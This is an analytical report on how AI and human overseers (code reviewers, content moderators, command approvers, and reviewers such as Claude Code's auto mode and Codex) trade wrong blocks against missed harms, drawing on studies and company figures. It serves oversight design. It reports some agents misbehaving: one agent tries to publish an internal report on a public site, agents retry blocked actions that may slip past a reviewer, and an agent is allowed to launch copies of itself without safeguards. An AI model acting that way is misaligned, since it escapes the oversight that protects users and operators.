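In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined why AI reviewers' comments go unresolved. They read 470 discussions between developers and three AI reviewers. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In the other 356, the most common explanation was that the developers had written the code that way on purpose (112 cases). Only 67 suggestions were simply incorrect.

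In one case, a reviewer suggested a different way to log a program's messages, and the developer replied that the existing way was the whole idea. Even a more skilled programmer could have made the same suggestion. The most active developers on a project gave this kind of explanation in 29% of their discussions, and the others in 17%, which suggests that a few people hold much of the knowledge behind these explanations.

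One remedy is to write down what reviewers need to know about the project. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers rated organisational support for review, which includes documenting unwritten knowledge for AI tools, among the most helpful strategies.

If an agent wrote the code, the record of its work can also help reviewers. This record contains the user's request, the agent's messages, and its commands with their results. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 339 pieces of agent-written code. All the reviewers could inspect the repository.

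| What the reviewer got besides the code | Known problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| Full record | 25.9% |
| User's request and agent's messages only | 29.0% |
| Full record, first turned into a list of questions to check | 30.4% |

The full record helped least, probably because reviewers opened only about a tenth of it. The version that turned it into questions helped most but also took the most time and tokens.

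Luo and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, but the number of comments is indirect evidence. Across all the tests, reviewers with the request and messages found known problems 545 times in 1,890 comments, while reviewers with only the code found them 428 times in 1,945 comments. The extra information doesn't seem to have helped just by making reviewers comment more. Some of the gain may have come from the user's request rather than the messages.

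In one example, an agent added a new way to convert data and assumed that it would still apply users' custom conversion rules. The reviewer saw this assumption in the agent's messages, wrote a small test and found that the new code did not apply the rules. The agent's explanation was wrong but helped the reviewer decide what to test, though it would have done harm if the reviewer had believed it without testing.

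### How familiar a human reviewer needs to be

People learn some of a project's unwritten facts by working on it. To see how much this helps, Bosu and colleagues trained a program to recognise useful comments and ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% for people who had reviewed the file before.

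The benefit of experience levelled off quickly. The share of useful comments rose until a reviewer had seen the file about five times, then stayed between 70% and 80%. Having changed the file once also helped in most projects, but reviewers who had changed it ten times did no better. New employees improved during their first year, but little after that.

Some of this improvement may not come from learning, because code authors may keep asking the same people to review a file if they already give good advice. The program also counted questions and praise as not useful, so a newcomer's low score doesn't mean that two-thirds of their comments were false alarms. Many newcomers were probably asking how the code worked, which takes up the author's time but helps the newcomers give better reviews later.

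A reviewer seems to need only modest experience with a file to make useful comments on it. Reviewers don't need to belong to the author's team either, since those from other teams made slightly more useful comments in all five projects. The study didn't measure missed bugs, so people who know a file very well may still catch bugs that others overlook.

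## Human moderators and approvers

A content moderator, who decides whether posts on a social media site break its rules, usually has less context than a code reviewer, who can get to know a project after a few looks at its files. The moderator usually sees a single post by a stranger and has a written policy and often only seconds to decide. The moderator may not know which dialect the post is in, what has just happened in the writer's town, or whether the writer is joking.

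That last fact can settle the case. Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, so the same word can be a greeting from a member and an insult from an outsider. A moderator who sees only the word can't tell which it is, like the overseer with two stale branches.

### Telling people which dialect they are reading

African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many Black Americans use, and outsiders often misread it. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores how toxic a text is, rated the first sentence at 95% and the second at 6%.

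They tested whether people judge such posts differently if they know the dialect. Paid online workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three groups. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by software, and the third had instructions to consider the writer's likely race. Here is how they answered for the AAE tweets:

| What workers knew besides the tweet | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
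|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Knowing a tweet's dialect made workers about a fifth less likely to think it could offend someone. It had no statistically significant effect on whether workers were offended themselves, but considering race did have one.

These figures look like a fall in wrong blocks, but some of the change could be new misses, because the researchers had no independent record of which tweets were offensive. The table could look the same if workers had become more lenient towards everything in AAE, including insults. Sap and colleagues also point out that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of them were white.

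Classifiers can learn errors like these, because companies train them on people's labels. When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on an existing collection of about 25,000 labelled tweets, it flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that people hadn't labelled offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white writers. The true rate of wrong flags could be higher, because these figures exclude any harmless tweets that people had wrongly labelled offensive.

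In *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), three people from outside Korea judged whether 12 Korean comments were offensive. Native Korean speakers had provided the answer key, which classed seven as offensive and five as not. The three people then judged the same comments with notes on the cultural background that a language model had written using web searches. The notes gave only facts and did not indicate whether a comment was offensive.

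The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 61% (from about 8 to 22 of 36 judgements). The first figure is worse than guessing, probably because people could also answer "I don't know". The study is tiny, and a second look at the same comments might have helped even without the notes. The language model GPT-4o also improved on these comments, from 67% to 92%.

An earlier test by the same researchers shows how a wrong block can happen. Two students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, marked a comment about "rooting out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because "root out" sounded violent. Koreans understood the phrase as referring to people who had helped Japan rule Korea as a colony, and did not find it offensive. The students knew what hate speech was but didn't know the relevant Korean history.

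General expertise in hate speech may also lead people to flag fewer posts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, though both groups had received training. As with the dialect experiment, fewer flags could mean fewer wrong blocks, more misses or both.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, hired the consultancy BSR to investigate. BSR's 2022 review drew on interviews, individual cases and Meta's internal data.

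BSR found that Meta wrongly removed some content and missed some harmful content in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more harmful content in Hebrew. BSR gave no error rates and warned that nobody knew how much content in either language broke the rules.

Much of the contrast may come from Meta checking Arabic posts more than Hebrew ones. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Checking more Arabic posts would produce more removals, both correct and wrong, even if the moderators in both languages were equally good.

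BSR suggested that missing knowledge made this worse. Arabic has many dialects, and Meta may not have sent Palestinian posts to people who understood theirs. The classifiers may also have been less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because they were trained on decisions by moderators who made mistakes with it. Hebrew varies less, and most of its speakers live in Israel, so its moderators were more likely to understand the language and the context. BSR listed these as possible causes for Meta to look into, but didn't measure how much each contributed.

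An employee of an outsourcing company was updating Meta's list of blocked hashtags using a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results during a crisis that partly concerned the mosque. Anyone who knew Jerusalem could have caught the mistake, and so could a second person who looked the term up online.

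Language skills would not have prevented some of the other removals. Meta's rules banned praise for groups it listed as dangerous, including Hamas, and made no exception for Hamas's work as the government of Gaza. A moderator who fully understood a post praising a local official might still have had to remove it. The first biology rules for Fable 5 had the same problem.

Reviewers who know the dialect also need enough time to read each post. On peak days the caseload rose to as much as ten times its normal level, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle it.

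BSR's review recommended that Meta do more to match Arabic posts to moderators by dialect or region. According to Meta (2025), a system that does this started in November 2024, more than two years after the review. Meta expects it to reduce errors but gave no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how much dialect matching helps.

Companies can match content to moderators who know its language only if software can first recognise that language. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) reports that this matching often fails for languages with little text to train software on, because the tools that identify them are poor. Knowledgeable moderators may therefore be least available to the speakers most likely to need them.

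### Local knowledge and local bias

A local moderator who knows the politics of a conflict may well have taken a side in it. A company that replaces an uninformed outsider with a local moderator could therefore get decisions that are better informed but less impartial.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) examines 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. About 60% of annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% thought the posts should have stayed up.

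Facebook's moderators may have lacked context that the annotators had, or the annotators may have been lenient towards posts they sympathised with. The study can't separate these explanations. The 60% isn't Facebook's error rate, since users chose which deletions to share and probably picked ones they thought unfair. But the gap between 60% and 71% is a little reassuring, because it suggests that some annotators could accept that a post broke the rules even though they would have left it up.

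Local bias can also increase blocking. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared how people rated posts about their own group with how others rated the same posts. People had a mild tendency to see more hate against their own group, though not in every group. The comparison doesn't show whether people excuse hate that comes from their own side, which is the greater worry in a conflict.

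Studies that treat local people's answers as correct can't detect a bias that most of those people share. Park and colleagues counted the Korean reading of the "collaborators" comment as right, but someone whose family had been accused of collaborating might disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* argues that members of one community can differ a good deal over reclaimed slurs, so a single moderator from the group can't speak for all of it.

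BSR found that Meta's systems affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently from other users, partly because of possible gaps in language and cultural knowledge. It found no sign that Meta or its employees had intentionally favoured either side. An overseer who knows nothing about a conflict can therefore be biased without intending it, because their errors can fall mostly on one side.

Local people can supply the facts while someone else makes the decision, as with the notes in the Korean study, which provides the knowledge with less of the bias. An outsider can check, for example, that #AlAqsa refers to a mosque. Meta already does something similar on a small scale. Its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes tools that can highlight slurs and the names of dangerous organisations for moderators by region, and explain what certain words mean. These tools are less useful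 for irony, which is hard to put into a glossary.

### What Meta's error figures measure

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer enforcement mistakes. By the middle of the year it had cut them by more than 75% in the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Rule-breaking content stayed about as common as before in most categories, so the improvement doesn't seem to have caused a general rise in misses.

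Meta later began to publish the worldwide precision of its removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and around 92% for Instagram in the first half of 2026.

About one in ten of Meta's removals is a mistake. But Meta removes less than 1% of all content, so it wrongly removes fewer than one post in 1,000. A company that wants to look careful will prefer to cite the error rate across all posts, though a person whose post was removed may care more about the rate among removals.

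Neither number says much about human moderators. On Facebook in the EU, software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, and more than half of the software's removals were of spam. The balance is very different for rules that depend on context:

| Rule | Removals made by software | Appealed removals that Meta reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
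| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| All rules | 81% | 35% |

(The last column divides the posts restored in those six months by the appeals received, and a few belong to different periods.)

On appeal, Meta reversed far fewer decisions about hateful conduct, bullying and violence than about nudity. The original decisions may have been more accurate, or the reviewers may have lacked the same knowledge as the first moderators. If the first moderator misread a dialect, a second person or program that doesn't understand it either will confirm the mistake.

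Meta's precision figure has the same weakness, because it depends on people who check a sample of removals. Meta acknowledges that these reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and it may have two of them check a case, with a third to break ties. This catches slips, but reviewers who don't know a dialect can still agree on the wrong answer.

Reviewers outside the platforms disagree with the platforms' decisions more often, at least in the cases they review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about several platforms, mostly Facebook and Instagram. The independent body rejected 45% of the hate speech removals it reviewed (35 of 77) and 70% of the decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech (1,006 of 1,433).

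People choose which disputes to bring, so these figures don't measure the platforms' overall error rates. But they show that the same rule can produce many errors in both directions, which a badly set threshold alone wouldn't explain.

Appeals are also a poor way to compare the accuracy of automatic moderation across languages. Users and moderators eventually got 23% of Facebook's automatic removals in Italian reversed, but only 11% in English and 6% in Slovenian. The software probably isn't most accurate in Slovenian. Slovenian speakers may appeal less, or the mix of posts may differ.

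Some wrong blocks have nothing to do with the overseer's knowledge. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a software bug that more than doubled wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

### People who approve an agent's commands

A programmer who approves an agent's commands usually has advantages over a moderator. The programmer wrote the request, often knows the project, and can ask the agent what a command is for. Before tools such as auto mode, Claude Code relied on the programmer to catch dangerous commands.

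Anthropic tested how well that works with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The researchers also had auto mode evaluate the same commands.

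| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where their help would have mattered most.

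Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The study also reports only misses, not how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in these sessions. Auto mode's low rate of wrong blocks comes from a separate test on employees' work.

The testers probably did worse than programmers would at work because of the setting. The code wasn't their own, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and a tester who wants to finish the job has little reason to stop it. This is again the problem of blame, since even an expert overseer may let a harmful action through if missing it has no consequences for them.

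Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Users in these sessions did have something to lose. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do different work, so the approvals might not explain the gap. Also, a model rather than a person graded the sessions.

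### Not understanding or not looking

In the experiment, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it can't explain why the testers missed about 83% at the start.

It helps to split the catch rate into two parts:

share caught = share read carefully × share recognised as dangerous when read

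Suppose the testers' ability to recognise danger didn't change during a session. Careful reading must then have fallen by about 70%, but the figures don't show where it started. These two extremes both fit:

| | Read carefully early | Read carefully late | Recognised when read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled testers who rarely look | 17% | 5% | 100% |
| Unskilled testers who look at first | 100% | 29% | 17% |

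Teaching the skilled testers more about commands would achieve nothing. If the unskilled testers learned to recognise every danger, their early catch rate would rise from 17% to 100%, but their late catch rate would rise only to 29%, because they don't read most of the later commands.

Fatigue may not explain the whole fall. People who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may contain more of them.

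Anthropic didn't vary the testers' expertise, so its study can't show which extreme is closer to the truth. A better experiment would give half of the testers a plain statement of what the command will do, such as "this permanently deletes 4,000 customer records", and the other half only the command. Within each half, the dangerous prompt would come early for some testers and late for others. If the statement helped a lot even on early prompts, the main problem would be that testers don't understand the commands. In real work, such statements could come from the list of observed effects that Caper gives its approver.

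Claude Code usage suggests that inattention is at least part of the problem. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of them, and 97% might even be too low.

Users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers in the experiment did the same, they were four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt as an ordinary one, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts, when they barely distinguished between the two.

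Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some or all shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the checks.

Approving prompts without reading them carefully may be reasonable when few of them are dangerous. If careful reading takes 20 seconds and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user has to read for about five and a half hours to reach one dangerous command. For a user who recognises every danger, this is worthwhile only if the average accident does more harm than losing that much time. A user who recognises 17% of dangers would have to read for about 33 hours to prevent one accident. Users who can't make sense of commands may therefore stop paying attention, because they gain little from reading them.

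People respond differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, so fatigue matters less, and users know better than anyone what they wanted done. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a harmless plan can still differ from what the user had in mind.

But the plan is also where a user could most easily clear up the vague requests behind many of auto mode's misses. A user who reads "delete all branches older than three months" in a plan may remember that one of those branches holds the customer's repair, but may not recognise the branch's name in the fortieth command of the afternoon.

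## What happens after a block

A wrong block can waste a few seconds or a night's work, depending on what happens next. A designer can reduce this loss, which is V in the threshold rule V / (V + H), by providing a fallback. For example, if a harmless action is worth 100 and a harmful one would do 1,000 in damage, the threshold without a fallback is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%.

| After a wrong block | Value lost | Threshold for blocking |
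|---|---|---|
| The work stops | 100 | 9.1% |
| A weaker model does the job 80% as well | 20 | 2.0% |
| The agent finds another way, at a cost of 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

If wrong blocks do little harm, the overseer can be more cautious and needs less competence. In the earlier bell-curve example, a weak overseer and a strong one could each catch half of the harmful actions, but the weak one wrongly blocked 16% of harmless actions and the strong one 2%. Over 1,000 harmless actions, the weak overseer makes 140 more wrong blocks. If each one only forces a retry, the added harm is 140 retries. If each one stops the work, and a stop is as bad as 100 retries, the added harm is equivalent to 14,000 retries.

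### Refuse and stop

Stopping the agent after a block prevents it from retrying a harmful action, but a wrong block then leaves the rest of the job undone. This is more likely to happen in long sessions. Auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, so if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in n harmless actions is 1 − 0.996^n.

| Harmless actions checked | Chance of at least one wrong block |
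|---|---|
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 500 | 87% |

If every block ended the session, more than half of sessions with 200 checked actions would fail because of a wrong block, even though these sessions average only 0.8 wrong blocks. The true share would probably be lower because real errors tend to cluster.

At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But this figure counts correct and wrong denials together. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a wrong denial.

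A block can end a task or barely interrupt it, depending on the product. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked Fable 5 request normally goes to an Opus model. Developers who use Fable 5 through its programming interface (API) get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Testers who used the API had to either score a refusal as a failure or retry with Opus.

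### Refuse with a reason and let the agent try again

Coding agents can usually try again after a block. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get round the block. Anthropic says the agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. OpenAI similarly tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, to continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise to stop and ask the user.

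In OpenAI's internal deployment, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the agent continued by a safer route after 4 of the 7 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. These figures combine correct and mistaken denials, so they don't show how often retrying lets an agent finish harmless work that was wrongly blocked.

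*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that tested something similar on 97,616 users in 33 communities on the discussion site Reddit. While users in the treatment group drafted a post, the site checked it against the community's rules, explained any problem and could refuse to accept the post until they fixed it. One community, for example, requires every title to end with a question mark. The control group posted as usual and risked having a post removed afterwards.

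Users with the guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, probably because some people gave up, but the number of their posts still up after 72 hours rose by 5.8%. Automatic removals fell by 34.9%. The rules were simple enough for a program to check and a user to satisfy, which makes a retry much easier than it would be after a vague refusal. The experiment changed both the timing of the block and the explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation alone helped.

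Agents add a new risk because each retry is another chance to get something harmful past the overseer. Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions. If each try had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time in three tries and 98% of the time in 20. The real chances are probably lower because the reviewer is likely to judge similar commands the same way, although an agent can also change the command between tries.

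The agent's second attempt may also be worse than its first. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. No block had caused the upload to fail, but a denial could lead an agent to improvise in the same way. Auto mode stopped the attempt to publish, and could do so only because it checked the alternative as well as the original action.

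### Limits on repeated denials

Both companies limit how many times an agent can be denied. Auto mode pauses and returns to asking a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues say that stopping after repeated denials makes the agent less likely to game the reviewer.

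Three denials in a row suggest either that the agent keeps attempting something harmful or that the overseer lacks a fact and keeps making the same mistake. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if wrong blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked only about once in 16 million times. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean auto mode's reviewer is missing context about the user's infrastructure. A person can supply that context, but a retry by the agent may not.

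A limit on total denials is less informative. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing harmful would reach twenty denials after about 5,000 checked actions. Codex's limit of ten in 50 applies to the rate instead, so it doesn't penalise long sessions in the same way.

If nobody is there to ask, the designer has to choose between losing the work and giving the agent more chances. Auto mode originally ended unattended runs that reached the limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This makes a mistaken reviewer less likely to ruin an overnight job, but it also gives a persistent agent more than twenty tries.

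### Hand the request to a weaker model

When a chatbot request is blocked, a different model can answer it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 now sends blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A wrongly blocked user then loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for a question about giraffes and a lot for drug design.

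After a switch, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user changes it back. The original request is still in the conversation, so it may then trigger another block. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those on biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

The weaker model may help with a request that really was harmful. The fallback is safe only if that model lacks the dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards of its own, and this needs checking again whenever the models change. For example, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 now passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology.

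A fallback that leaves users only slightly worse off can also make broad blocking easier to accept. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than an outright refusal.

Users can judge the loss only if they know about the switch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development in a 319-page safety document. Users who missed the disclosure might have blamed a poor result on their own question, or trusted an answer they would otherwise have checked.

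OpenAI's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes a system that reroutes suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. After repeated flags, the system can reroute all of the account's requests until the user gets verified or the restriction ends. A security researcher whose ordinary work is repeatedly flagged could therefore lose access to the stronger model even for unrelated tasks.

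### Ask the user

The user often knows a fact that the overseer lacks, such as whether anyone still needs a branch. A wrong block then delays the work until the user answers, which may take ten seconds if they are watching and eight hours if they are asleep.

People may approve requests without reading them, as paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Asking less often may help. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have sent the user 720 requests, while automatic review left 3. At 20 seconds per request, reading them carefully would take four hours with manual approval and one minute with automatic review.

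Codex and auto mode both limit what an approval covers. In Codex, a user can approve one denied action for one retry, and the reviewer checks the action again, taking the approval into account. It can still refuse if the user has no authority to override that kind of denial. Auto mode requires the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't specify the branch. These rules make it harder for an agent to treat approval of one action as permission for another, but they also require more typing from a user who intended exactly what the agent did.

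### Allow an appeal

Appeals are mostly for decisions that can wait. Since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that made them, and the platforms have reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025.

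In some systems, few people appeal. YouTube's Content ID looks for copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets the copyright owner claim the advertising money or block the video. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of that year's 2.2 billion claims and won over 65% of those disputes.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 65% of the claims were wrong, or that fewer than 1% were. Here are two invented platforms that each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly:

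| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 200 (20%) | 200 (5%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 180 (2%) | 180 (3%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 53% | 53% |

The two platforms have the same number of appeals and the same success rate, but Platform B makes four times as many mistakes. Its users may have lost faith in appeals or may not know they can appeal. To measure the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

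Success rates also depend on which cases are counted. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026. But in 72% of all its cases, the platform didn't send the content and the user won by default. Including those cases, users won 88% of the time. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 43% of appeals as approved, 39% as rejected and 19% as duplicates. Without the duplicates, the success rate is 52%.

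On YouTube, uploaders often win disputes because the claimant drops the claim or doesn't reply in time. Such wins by default also create a new risk, because a harmful post can be restored when nobody defends its removal.

Appeals are also slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and by then a post about a protest has lost most of its value, even if the appeal succeeds. For professionals whom a classifier keeps blocking, verifying who they are may work better than having them appeal each block. Anthropic and OpenAI offer this verification to security professionals, and Anthropic also offers it to life-science organisations.

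### When people route round the overseer

A user who is tired of interruptions may switch the overseer off instead of appealing, so overblocking can cause misses. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a general-purpose tool such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

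Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point skipped the checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found similar behavior at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python" and others switched to a mode with no sandbox. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

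An overseer catches nothing in a session where it isn't running, so

share of harm caught = recall × share of harmful actions it gets to check

Auto mode's fast check alone caught 93.4% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for the full two-stage version, but it also wrongly blocked far more actions. If those extra wrong blocks led people to switch it off in more than about 11% of sessions, the fast check alone would catch less harm overall than the two-stage version. This estimate assumes that harm is spread evenly across sessions and that nobody switches off the two-stage version.

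Nobody has shown that wrong blocks have an effect of that size. The companies' figures describe users who mostly had to approve commands by hand, so the figures may reflect annoyance with constant approval requests more than with mistaken refusals. Some people who turn the checks off may be working in a disposable environment with little to damage. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. Neither company compared similar users who had experienced different numbers of wrong blocks, and both published the figures to explain why people should use their automatic reviewers instead.

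Gusto says it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. This is one customer's account, but it directly describes how fatigue can lead to bypassing, which the usage figures can't show.

Designers can limit the damage without knowing the cause. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code and restores them when the user leaves it. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to widen the sandbox a little, for example by allowing the command that runs a project's tests rather than every command that starts with "python". The reviewer then has fewer harmless actions to misjudge, and it still checks actions that could do serious damage.

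## Knowing the task while staying independent of the agent

An overseer often learns about a task by getting closer to the agent. It can read the agent's explanations or run on the same model, and a human overseer may come from the industry they now inspect. Any of these can reduce wrong blocks by helping the overseer understand more of what it sees, but the overseer may then make the same mistakes as the agent.

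### Four kinds of independence

| Independence of | An overseer loses it when | Competence that puts it at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | it gains if the task gets finished | Knowing what the task is worth |
| Information | it gets its facts from the agent | Knowing the situation |
| Model or training | it learned the work the way the agent did | Being able to do the task |
| Employer | whoever profits from the agent's work also pays or runs the overseer | Knowing the situation and being able to do the task, since insiders usually know most |

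An overseer can be independent of the agent in some of these ways but not others. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a different job from the agent, but it runs on a model from the same company and reads the agent's messages. A user who approves commands has their own information and training, but wants the task done.

Knowing what a task is worth doesn't have to compromise an overseer's goals. An overseer can know that a repair is worth 100 and gain nothing from the repair being done. Its independence is at risk when it is rewarded for finished work or takes the agent's word for what the task is worth.

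Knowing what counts as harm is the safest competence to add to an overseer, because someone other than the agent can write the rules. But two classifiers trained on the same labels will share the mistakes in those labels, such as misreadings of a dialect.

### How often two checks miss the same harm

Suppose one check misses a share a of harmful actions and a second check misses a share b. If P is the share that both miss, the correlation between their misses is

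r = (P − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two checks always miss the same actions. Rearranging gives the share of harm that gets past both:

P = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation (r) | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A well-meaning agent can count as the first check, since it proposes a harmful action mostly when it has failed to recognise the harm. Suppose the agent and the overseer each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5. Both then miss 5.5% of harmful actions, so the overseer misses 55% of the harmful actions the agent proposes. A test on a general collection of harmful actions would show a miss rate of only 10%, so it is much better to test an overseer on the mistakes of the agent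 it will check.

A more competent overseer can still be the better choice even if its errors are more like the agent's. Here the first check misses 10%, and a designer chooses between an outsider who knows little about the work and an insider who knows it well:

| Second check | Misses on its own | Correlation with first check | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Insider | 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
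| Insider who thinks more like the first check | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% |

The insider is better as long as the correlation is below about 0.38.

That comparison leaves out wrong blocks, where the insider probably has a bigger advantage. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the outsider wrongly blocks 10% of harmless actions while the insider wrongly blocks 1%. Over 10,000 actions, the insider in the last row lets through about 0.08 more harmful actions than the outsider but makes about 900 fewer wrong blocks, ignoring any that the first check would have made anyway. The outsider is the better choice only if a harmful action does more than about 11,700 times as much damage as a wrong block.

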